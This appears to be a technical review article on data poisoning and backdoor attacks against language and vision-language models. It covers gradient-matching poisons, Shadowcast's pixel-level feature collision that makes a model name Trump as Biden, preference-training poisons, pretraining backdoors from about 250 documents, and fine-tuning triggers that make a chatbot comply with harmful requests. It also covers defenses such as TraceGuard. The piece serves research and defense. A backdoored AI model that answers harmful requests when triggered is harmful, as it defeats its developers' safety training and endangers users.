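|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews | 67,439 examples | Negative sentences with the trigger that the model called positive, out of 100 | 49% with 50 poisons | 100% with 50 poisons |
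| Generating text | About 50,000 Reddit comments | Generated texts about the phone that people judged negative, out of 100 | Nearly 20% with 150 poisons | Effect begins at about 50 poisons |
| Translating German into English | 160,239 sentence pairs | Translations with the exact wrong phrase, out of 36 | Over 40% with 150 poisons | 100% with more than 30 poisons |

The first row is for a film title, one of three triggers in the review experiment. In the translation experiment, Wallace and colleagues tried to turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". They had to relax their rule and let poisons mention coffee, and they repeated some poisons to reach 150. They suspect translation is harder to poison because a source sentence leaves little freedom in how to translate it.

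The text-generation result is the most relevant to chatbots, and the weakest. Although the model was small and 150 poisons made up about 0.3% of its fine-tuning examples, at most one in five of its texts about the phone were negative. The poison was also less concealed than the attack's name suggests. The two examples in the paper no longer contain the phone's name, but they still complain about phones under other names. The model may have extended those complaints to a similar product, in which case the poison showed nearly all of the behaviour openly and left out only the phone's name.

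Wallace and colleagues checked whether the review attack worked by feature collision. In a two-dimensional plot of sentence features before poisoning, many poisons were farther from the trigger sentences than ordinary training examples were, so the researchers concluded that feature collision can't be the only reason the attack works. The plot can misrepresent distances because it flattens a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the conclusion fits the method, which optimises the effect of a training step, not feature similarity.

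After poisoning, some of the poisons lay near the trigger sentences, which made them easier to find. A defender who knew the trigger could rank training examples by their distance from sentences containing it, but had to inspect 1,555 of the 6,970 examples to find 42 of the 50 poisons. Ranking by perplexity doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it found only 18 poisons in the first 622 examples, because many genuine film reviews are also oddly written.

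### Gradient matching in pretraining

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient matching to models trained from scratch on billions of tokens. The aim was to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens, then adds poison that should teach the model to link the two. The secret sequence never appears in the data, so a developer can't suppress the response by blocking outputs that repeat training text.

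The criterion is the same as for images. The sum of the poisons' gradients should point in the same direction as the gradient of the loss on the secret response after the secret prompt. To optimise this over text, Bouaziz and colleagues temporarily replace each token with a mixture of tokens, using a technique called the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. At every position of a poison, the attacker keeps a list of adjustable scores $\psi_k$, one for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The mixture gives token $k$ the weight

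$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{(\psi_k+\gamma_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\psi_j+\gamma_j)/\tau}}$$

The $\gamma_k$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, so picking the token with the largest $\psi_k+\gamma_k$ is the same as drawing a token at random with its softmax probability. The formula replaces that single choice with a weight for each token, and a lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on one token. If three tokens have totals $\psi_k+\gamma_k$ of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at $\tau=1$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $\tau=0.6$, the value in the paper, they are about 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03.

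The surrogate receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, which lies in their convex hull. Unlike a real token, this average can change by small amounts, so the attacker can use gradients to improve the scores. After 200 rounds, the attacker samples real tokens from the optimised distributions. This step may lose some of the match, because the gradients were aligned for mixtures of tokens and not for the final text.

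Bouaziz and colleagues made 64 poisons of 256 tokens for each secret and scattered copies of them through the training data. They then trained new models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on 10 billion. The main experiments poisoned 0.003% of the tokens, or about 150,000 out of 5 billion. Crafting the poisons took a lot of compute because the surrogate models had trained on 20 billion tokens, or 100 billion for the smallest size, more than the victim models had.

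### What the p-values measure

The main results are p-values, the probability of seeing at least as strong a response from a model that never trained on the poisoned data. The secret response is random, so each of its tokens has a chance of $\ell/V$ of appearing among such a model's $\ell$ most probable tokens, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For the top 20 out of 49,136 tokens, that is about 0.04%. If four one-token secrets all appear in the top 20, the p-value is

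$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4\approx 3\times10^{-14}$$

With the 360-million-parameter model and four one-token secrets, the method reached p-values as low as $10^{-14}$. Bouaziz and colleagues compared it with a simpler way to avoid printing the secret, which puts each possible pair of a prompt token and a response token into otherwise random text. The simpler method reached only $10^{-4}$, roughly what one correct token out of four would give. Inserting the secret word for word worked best, but a developer can filter the secret out of the model's answers.

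The model with 1.4 billion parameters reached $10^{-55}$ on four secrets of five tokens each, compared with about $0.0016$ for the word-pair method.

Such small p-values are convincing evidence that a model trained on the data, but they make the poison's control over the model look greater than it is. If only four of the 20 secret tokens appeared in the top 20, the p-value would already be about $10^{-10}$, and the model might never write the secret response. The p-values are also misleading in the tests where the surrogate and the victim had different sizes. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, poisons from the three surrogates, smallest to largest, gave p-values of $8\times10^{-4}$, $2\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-11}$. The formula gives exactly these values when one, two and three of the four secret tokens appear in the top ten. Larger surrogates seem to make better poisons,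 but the evidence is a difference of two tokens between the smallest surrogate and the largest.

Success also rose with model size. For five-token secrets, the share of response tokens in the top 20 was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. The figures didn't change after the victim fine-tuned each model on another billion clean tokens of the same kind of text. But an appendix gives only 25% for the middle size at the same poisoning rate and response length, so results may differ considerably between secrets.

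In the same appendix, Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether the rate or the amount of poison matters. They doubled the training data twice, from 5 to 20 billion tokens, and halved the poisoning rate each time, so the amount of poison stayed the same. The share in the top 20 was 25%, 25% and 20%, which suggests that the amount mattered more than the rate, though they tested only a small range and a single secret.

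In a preprint of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) assumed that the data owner knows the victim's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the final version, they assumed only that the owner knows the tokenizer and that the model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. They also ran a test with a different tokenizer, in which 59% of the secret tokens reached the top 20. The victims were all trained with variants of one recipe, so it's unclear how well the poisons would transfer to a very different model.

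The poisons are also easy to spot. They look like random fragments, and a standard text-quality classifier rated every one of them low. Making them readable, which Bouaziz and colleagues didn't try to do, would add another constraint to an already difficult search.

*Winter Soldier* is good evidence that gradient matching can teach a language model something that never appears in its training data. The model learned a response of at most ten random tokens to a prompt that nobody would type by accident. To give a chatbot a political bias or make it leak private data, an attacker would need it to respond sensibly to many different prompts, and would have to express that behaviour as a gradient to match.

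### Optimising text for a chosen behaviour

Two projects from 2026 try to work backwards from a wanted behaviour to the training text. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) edits existing training documents using influence functions, the estimates that Koh and Liang used in their image attack. It picks the documents with the most influence on the behaviour and changes them in ways that should strengthen it.

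On CIFAR-10, they edited 100 of 45,000 images and retrained a small network for the last of its ten passes through the data. The probability of the intended class rose in all 2,000 trials, and the model chose that class in 37% of trials, up from 10% before the edits. The starting figure was 10% because they tried all ten classes for each image, including the one the model already chose.

The results on language were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters to encrypt text by shifting each letter a given number of places. They then tried to make it use the wrong shift by editing the embeddings during retraining, rather than the text. In one example, the edits raised the log-probability of the wrong answer by 2.24, but the model still gave the right answer a high probability. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker couldn't edit the embeddings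 directly.

*Infusion* used real tokens in a test on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to make it prefer one animal word to another. Some predictions changed, but the paper calls its language experiments preliminary and reports that the method works best at strengthening behaviour the model has already learned. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which instead rewrites influential fine-tuning responses, says that *Infusion* changes behaviour reliably only on images and that its effects on language models fade with longer training.

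In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write training data for the target model. The reward for each example is how much it contributes to a chosen property of the target model, calculated with higher-order gradients. Fine-tuning the target model on only these examples made the weights of its last layer encode the pattern of a QR code.

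This precise control shows that text can move a model's parameters towards a state that the text doesn't describe. But the experiment doesn't demonstrate poisoning, because the experimenters supplied all the fine-tuning examples. A poisoner usually supplies a small fraction, and the rest of the data also affects the model. The method also needs a goal that can be written as a differentiable function of the model, which is easier for a pattern in the weights than for, say, a subtle bias in medical advice.

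None of these methods is designed to surround a target in feature space. A search of recent preprints found no convex polytope attack on a text generator, only attacks on images and on text classifiers. An attacker using the cone would have to find natural contexts whose features surround the target at every token of the answer, and keep those features around the target while the model trains.

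## Do they work on chatbots that learn from images and text?

Many chatbots also accept pictures, which an attacker can alter in smaller steps than text allows. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors. A connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model normally gets from its embedding table. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and generates a reply.

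Developers teach the combined model to discuss pictures by fine-tuning it on images paired with text, such as detailed captions. According to *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), this stage typically freezes the encoder and trains other parts, such as the connector or the language model. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of prompt injection through images, froze both the encoder and the connector.

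### Why feature collision fits

A frozen encoder suits feature collision even better than a frozen classifier does. Let $F(x)$ be the encoder's output for image $x$, and let $\theta$ be the parameters of everything after it. For a given question, the model's probability of giving reply $y$ depends on the image only through $F(x)$:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=g_\theta\big(y, F(x)\big)$$

If a poison $p$ and a target $t$ satisfy $F(p)=F(t)$, the model must treat them identically for every value of $\theta$, so even fine-tuning the whole language model cannot separate them. In practice, $F(p)$ and $F(t)$ match only approximately. The language model could in principle learn to tell them apart, but its output would have to change sharply in response to a small difference.

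The convex polytope attack's guarantee doesn't hold for these chatbots, because a whole network follows the encoder instead of one linear layer. Suppose the feature is a single number, with two poisons at −2 and 2 and the target at 0. Unlike a linear layer, a network can compute a curved score such as $F(x)^2-1$, which is 3 at both poisons and −1 at the target.

An accurate caption of the visible picture replaces the clean label. A reviewer who compares the caption with the picture finds nothing wrong, but anyone who reads a plainly written text poison can see what a chatbot would learn from it.

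### How Shadowcast makes its poison

Xu and colleagues wanted a model to describe any picture of one concept (the original concept) as if it showed another (the destination concept). In one task, the original concept is Donald Trump and the destination concept is Joe Biden. Each poison is a photograph of Biden paired with a caption about him. The photograph is altered so that the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a photograph of Trump. During fine-tuning, the model learns to associate Trump-like features with text about Biden.

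With $x_d$ as the clean Biden photograph and $x_o$ as the Trump photograph, the attack looks for

$$\min_{p}\;\|F(p)-F(x_o)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p-x_d\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Unlike the original feature collision attack, this version has a hard limit, $\epsilon$, on how much each pixel can change. Xu and colleagues set it at 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels. Making the poison takes 2,000 steps, or about 86 seconds on one graphics processor. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's image encoder but not of its language model.

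For the captions, an existing vision-language model describes the clean photograph, and a language model then rewrites the description to emphasize the destination concept. The rewriting matters because a correct caption may not mention that concept. For example, a description of a salad might not say that salad is healthy.

The attack targets a whole concept, so the researchers collected about 200 photographs of each concept to craft the poisons and paired them at random. They tested the poisoned models on 200 other photographs of the original concept.

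### Wrong names and misleading descriptions

The main victim was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean image-caption pairs plus the poisons, with its encoder frozen. In two of the four tasks, the goal was to make the model identify Trump as Biden, or a car's "check engine" light as its "low fuel" light. A reply counted as a success if it named the destination concept and not the original one.

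The success rate passed 60% with 30 poisons, under 1% of the examples. With 50 poisons, or 1.4%, it exceeded 95% for the politicians and 80% for the warning lights. The attack also succeeded on more than half of the test images on MiniGPT-v2, another open model, with about 50 poisons. The poisoned models' scores on VizWiz and GQA, two benchmarks of questions about images, stayed close to the clean model's even at higher poisoning rates, so routine testing would probably miss the attack.

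In the other two tasks, the attacker tries to persuade users by making the model describe hamburgers and fries as healthy food, and children's video games as good for physical health. GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply made the misleading claim, and its judgments matched those of human evaluators 99% of the time. The evaluators also found the poisoned models' replies coherent.

It's less clear how much of this is persuasion. In the published examples from a model trained with 100 poisons, a poisoning rate of 2.8%, the model calls a hamburger with fries healthy because it supposedly consists of tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, or of broccoli and lean-sounding protein. The model seems to be describing a different meal, as a feature collision would make it do, instead of making a dishonest case for this one. One reply does argue a case, claiming that video games improve reflexes and coordination.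 But the clean model already called video games good for physical health on about half of the test images, so a 50% success rate in that task would mean the poison had no effect.

### Other encoders and altered images

Xu and colleagues also crafted poison on two surrogates, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on it. The attack was weaker overall but generally still worked, and more poison usually helped. The exception was the junk food task with poison from MiniGPT-v2. The poison transferred better than feature collision did to most unseen image classifiers, although Xu and colleagues used only one surrogate at a time.

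Random resizing and cropping of the training images did not stop the attack in any of the four tasks. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, left it effective in three. In most cases, the success rate rose when the attacker accounted for the compression while crafting the poison. Xu and colleagues did not test any filter designed to detect poison.

### From captions to preferences

Zhang et al. (2025), in *MP-Nav*, report that Shadowcast becomes significantly more effective when the attacker chooses both the concepts and the images deliberately. They argue that earlier attackers chose them at random, which can weaken the poisoning.

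In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) moved the attack to preference training and replaced feature collision with gradient matching. Their poison is a slightly altered photograph of Biden with two replies, one naming Biden and the other naming Trump. The annotation correctly marks the Biden reply as better. As in Shadowcast, the attacker wants the trained model to call Trump "Biden".

In direct preference optimization, the training loss for an image $x$ with better reply $y^+$ and worse reply $y^-$ is

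$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the model before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. When training starts, the two models are identical, so $m=0$ and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big)$$

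A training step on the poison therefore makes "Biden" more probable relative to "Trump" for the altered photograph of Biden. The attacker wants the same change for photographs of Trump. Jian and Yang alter the poison's pixels, again by at most 8 levels, until the update from training on the poison points in a similar direction to the update that would produce that change. They then keep the pairs whose updates should help most.

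They added the poison to 12,283 clean preference pairs and trained Qwen3-VL-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on the combined data. The table gives the percentage of 200 unseen images of the original concept for which a judge model found the attacker's answer in its response. The poisoning rates are shares of preference pairs.

| Method | Trump as Biden, 2% poison | Red car as blue, 5% poison | Red traffic light as green, 2% poison |
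|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Feature collision | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Openly swapped preferences | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| Random pixel changes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Gradient matching worked about as well as marking the wrong reply as better, and it needed no false annotations. Feature collision mostly failed, even at a 2% poisoning rate, which means about 250 poisons, five times as many as Shadowcast needed for the same two politicians. Jian and Yang suggest that it failed because replies carry finer distinctions than class labels do. But the comparison covers only one small model, and the researchers who ran it had designed the competing method. The model and the training stage both differ from Shadowcast's, so we can't tell from this test which difference made feature collision fail.

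Gradient matching still depends on knowing the victim model. When Jian and Yang used poison made with the 2-billion-parameter model to train three other models, the success rate of the politician attack fell to between 12.5% and 20.5%. The traffic-light attack transferred better, with a success rate of 41–59%.

### Looking for disagreement between image and text

A filter that only checks whether each caption fits its image is unlikely to find these poisons, because the captions do fit. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Shadowcast and MP-Nav and ran several filters on the training data. A standard filter that measures the similarity between image and caption found no poisons from either attack. Another, which uses vision-language models to check for inconsistencies, found 14% of the Shadowcast poisons and none from MP-Nav.

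TraceGuard compares each image-text pair with the rest of the dataset. It uses public encoders to find the ten nearest neighbours of each image and of each text. If an image lies among pictures of one concept while its text lies among descriptions of another, the pair is suspicious. The nearest-neighbour filter for classifiers worked similarly, with labels instead of captions. TraceGuard also searches for phrases that recur in suspicious pairs but are rare elsewhere, and it uses the data to set how many pairs to remove.

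It removed every poison from both attacks, along with 7.4% of the clean examples in the Shadowcast test and 4.5% in the MP-Nav test. MP-Nav's success rate fell from 94.3% to 0.7%. Performance on clean inputs fell by 14 percentage points, but it fell by 17 points with an idealised filter that knew which examples were poisoned and removed the same number, so the loss can't be explained by a poor choice of examples to remove.

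Li and colleagues also report serious weaknesses in TraceGuard. It removed 5–10% of each poison-free dataset from a single source, and 20% of one from mixed sources. Against a different attack, a backdoor called BadCLIP++, it missed the poisons at every tested poisoning rate below 5%.

The DPOison-VL poisons may be harder to find. Jian and Yang tried three filters that look for images with unusual features, and the best did about as well as removing images at random. They did not test a filter that compares the neighbours of images with those of texts.

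### Poisoning the encoder itself

The image encoder was trained on data too, often by contrastive training on image-caption pairs from the web. A text encoder learns alongside it, and training makes each image's features more similar to those of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. If $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$, the loss for image $j$ is

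$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A matching loss for each caption compares it with all the images.

The other captions in the batch act as wrong classes, so an attacker can poison this training by pairing images of dogs with captions about boats. Nobody inspects hundreds of millions of pairs by hand, so even such obvious mismatches can go unnoticed. Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, cite an attack that needed only three poisoned examples out of 3 million. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) found that attacks can exploit both the image and text sides.

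Semantic Shield is meant to stop the encoder from learning the false association. Before training, a language model lists visible details that each caption implies, such as paws or thick fur. Training then matches patches of the image to these details and penalises the encoder for attending to patches that match none of them. Image-caption pairs that match poorly overall also count for less in training. Ishmam and Thomas report that this works better against both mismatched captions and backdoors than earlier defences did. But they designed it for images that don't show what their captions describe, so it might do little against a Shadowcast poison, in which every visible detail fits the caption.

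Image generators can be poisoned in a similar way. Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which artists can use to protest against scraping, alters a picture of a dog so that its features resemble a cat's, but keeps the caption "dog". Unlike Shadowcast, which changes how a model describes the hidden concept, Nightshade changes what a generator draws for the word in the caption, so a request for a dog may produce a cat. *DP^2-VL* (2026) also uses poisoning defensively, to protect private photographs from people who fine-tune vision-language models on them.

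### How far this resembles commercial training

The Shadowcast experiments closely resemble how a small company might adapt an open model to its own pictures, but they are much less like the training of a large commercial chatbot. LLaVA-1.5 goes through the 3,500 pairs once, in batches of 128, so training takes only about 28 updates, and 50 poisons average nearly two per batch. The text-only recipe based on Olmo 3 has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, so the same 1.4% poisoning rate would require about 30,000 poisons.

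Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisons but not the amount of clean data, so their results don't show whether an attacker would need 30,000 poisons for a larger dataset or still only 50. A larger dataset would probably also contain many correctly captioned photographs of someone as famous as Trump. When attacks on classifiers failed, clean images close to the target were a main reason. An obscure person or product would have less of this protection.

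Developers of commercial systems seldom publish which parts of a model they train at each stage. If they also train the encoder, it can learn to separate the poison from the original concept, as image classifiers did when training changed all their layers. Shadowcast was tested only with a frozen encoder.

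## How does plainly written poison work, and how many examples does it take?

Shadowcast hides its poison in the pixels because a reviewer might compare a picture with its caption. Pretraining text has no separate label to check, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. An attacker who wants a model to produce certain text after a trigger can simply write documents in which that text follows the trigger.

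This makes most of the techniques used in the image attacks unnecessary. Gradient matching has to imitate the gradient of an example that the attacker can't use. A text attacker can write the desired example directly, which gives the desired gradient on any network.

Optimising the choice of poison may not help. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate model to pick the fine-tuning examples that would carry the trigger. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) point out in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* that this method did worse than random choice when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, though it carried over better to tasks about toxic language.

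### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues ran what were then the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that makes roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random positions in the data and trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

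Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

They measured success by perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

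$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 pieces of unseen text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by at least 50, a level at which the text had visibly degraded.

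With 100 poisons the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, most consistently with 500 poisons.

The poisons averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain $250\times1{,}680=420{,}000$ tokens. For the largest model, that is a poisoning rate of

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

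of the tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard 12 billion tokens, the rate is 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, and the result was about the same.

The larger models trained on more data, and larger models also tend to learn more from each example. The required number of poisoned examples might therefore look constant only because extra clean data dilutes the poison while extra parameters make up for it. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against strong dilution, since a fourfold change in clean data made little difference at a fixed model size, but they cover only the two smaller sizes. No run used between 100 and 250 poisoned examples, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range and could vary somewhat with model size.

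### Spreading the same poison differently

Gibberish is easy to learn because the model only has to spread its probability over the vocabulary after the trigger appears, without reproducing any particular text. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a switch from English to German, which requires the model to keep writing sensible text. In these poisoned examples, a German translation replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger.

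To save computing time, the researchers resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from its halfway point. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared. At every rate, the share of triggered continuations that switched language depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far.

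The model needed more poisons when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so 1,000 poisons are spread over about two updates when they fill half of each batch, and about ten when they fill a tenth. Real attackers would seldom face this problem, because poisons scattered through a web-sized corpus rarely share a batch.

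They also tested whether a model is harder to poison after training on a lot of clean text. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's training and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison, at the same learning rate (the size of the training steps). The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches. Four full batches contain 4,096 poisons, though, so this experiment doesn't show the smallest number that works.

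### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model that normally refuses harmful requests. The poisons taught it to comply when the trigger followed the request. The rest of the data consisted of harmless instructions with ordinary answers and harmful requests with refusals. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply complied. For a given number of poisons, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

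The backdoor was also fairly precise. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on all requests without the trigger and on 93% of those with a similar-looking string. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a model fine-tuned without poison fell to 50%, so the damage came from the fine-tuning data in general.

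GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern but needed more poison than Llama to comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues couldn't establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German instead, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty poisons are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

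They fitted a formula to these results. With $k$ poisons among $n$ examples, it is

$$\text{ASR}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}\quad\text{so}\quad k\approx\frac{\ln\big(\ln(1/\text{ASR})\,/\,\ln(n/2)\big)}{\ln 0.9}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the numerator is about −3.33 with 1,000 examples and −3.88 with 100,000, so a dataset 100 times as large needs about 17% more poisoned examples. The formula gives 32 and 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments needed, probably because the 0.9 in it is rounded. The rounding doesn't affect the ratio between the two counts. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data about as well, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

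The learning rate had a far greater effect than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5-turbo from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. On Llama, poison worked best when spread evenly. Poison concentrated at the end of training worked if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero, as it does in many training recipes. So the number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" when only the amount of clean data changes, but it can vary with the training method.

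Tan, Huang and Li (2025) later found the same kind of threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap*, using poisons that contain no harmful answers. Each poison paired an unsafe request and a trigger with a one-word agreement. On Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, about 50 poisons made the agreement nearly certain, with little difference between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, with success rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 tended to agree and then stop, so a model can learn the trigger without producing the harmful answer.

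A more elaborate behaviour took more poisoned examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that uses software tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 reached the 90% threshold for success. Near the boundary between failure and success, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When they outnumbered clean examples, most of the successfully poisoned models also misbehaved on more than 2% of inputs without the trigger.

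### Why clean data dilutes a backdoor so little

A toy model shows how the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose a model has two parameters. One, $\theta$, affects its output on every input, and the other, $\varphi$, affects only inputs that contain the trigger. Clean examples fit best when the parameters are 0, and poisoned examples fit best when they are 1. Each training step on an example moves the parameters that affect it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the best value for that example.

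Clean and poisoned examples both move $\theta$. If the poisoning rate is $\varepsilon$, the average step is $\eta(\varepsilon-\theta)$, so $\theta$ settles near $\varepsilon$. Doubling the clean data roughly halves the poison's effect. But clean examples never contain the trigger, so only poisons move $\varphi$. After $k$ of them,

$$\varphi = 1-(1-\eta)^k$$

With $\eta=0.01$, $\varphi$ reaches 0.63 after 100 poisons and 0.92 after 250, however many clean examples come between them. With $\eta=0.02$, $\varphi$ reaches 0.92 after 125 poisons, which fits the strong effect of the learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo.

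No real network has a parameter used only for one trigger, and clean training disturbs the association a little. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. Still, based on the toy model, we might expect the number of poisoned examples needed to stay nearly constant when almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the poison.

Their fine-tuning experiments meet this condition by design. They always included as many refusals as poisons, and the data they scaled up to 100,000 examples consisted of harmless instructions, which don't show a model how to answer a harmful request. A developer who added 100,000 refusals instead might get a different result, especially if some contained strings like the trigger.

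### When the clean data pushes back

The poisoning rate should matter more if the attacker wants to change behaviour on ordinary inputs, where clean examples counteract the poison. The clearest case is an attack meant to make the model worse in general. In the toy model, clean inputs fit best at $\theta=0$, so if the loss is $\theta^2/2$, poisoning raises it by $\varepsilon^2/2$. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove more generally that if the loss is smooth and the clean model is at a minimum, a small poisoning rate shifts the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and raises the clean loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

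Their measurements on real language models were less tidy. They corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens, using higher rates than backdoor studies do, and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matched clean model. The relative increase $\Delta$ followed a power law,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

but $a$ wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on rare but informative training examples, which they treat as a hypothesis for language models. Whatever the right exponent, the damage depends on the rate, so someone who wants to make a chatbot worse for everyone has to keep up with the growth of the training data.

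Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, describe another attack in which the ratio of poisoned to clean examples should matter. The attacker tries to make a model leak a secret, such as an identity number, from somebody else's training data. To do this, the attacker uses gradient matching to craft poisons that make similar but false strings less probable, so that the model memorises the true one. By their analysis, the strength of the poisons' effect is proportional to that ratio.

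A false fact, such as a false claim about a vaccine, needs no trigger because any question about the vaccine can bring it out. But the training data probably contains many true statements on the same subject. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is about 2,000 short articles.

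The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay the same. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would be enough. The backdoor experiments can't show which estimate is closer, because their clean data didn't contradict the poison. An obscure subject, on which the web offers little accurate text, would probably need fewer articles than a famous one.

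### When the answer has to look right

A reviewer can check a fine-tuning example's answer against its question. A dirty-label poison pairs the trigger with a wrong answer, while a clean-label poison adds the trigger to an example whose answer is already correct. Raghuram and colleagues compared the two on FLAN-T5, a family of small language models, which they fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. They measured success as the share of negative test reviews containing the trigger that the model labeled positive.

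On short film reviews, it took 181 clean-label poisons, about 2.6% of the 6,920 training examples, to reach 99.2%. These were positive reviews with a trigger phrase added at the end. With dirty labels, 17 negative reviews marked "positive" gave 100%.

The factor $1-q$ from feature collision explains the difference, where $q$ is the probability the model already gives to the labelled answer. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for an ordinary positive review, the factor is 0.05, and adding the trigger leaves little to correct. For a negative review labelled "positive", $q$ might be 0.05 and the factor 0.95, which is 19 times as large. The other words in that review also point towards "negative", so the model can reduce its loss only by relying on the trigger.

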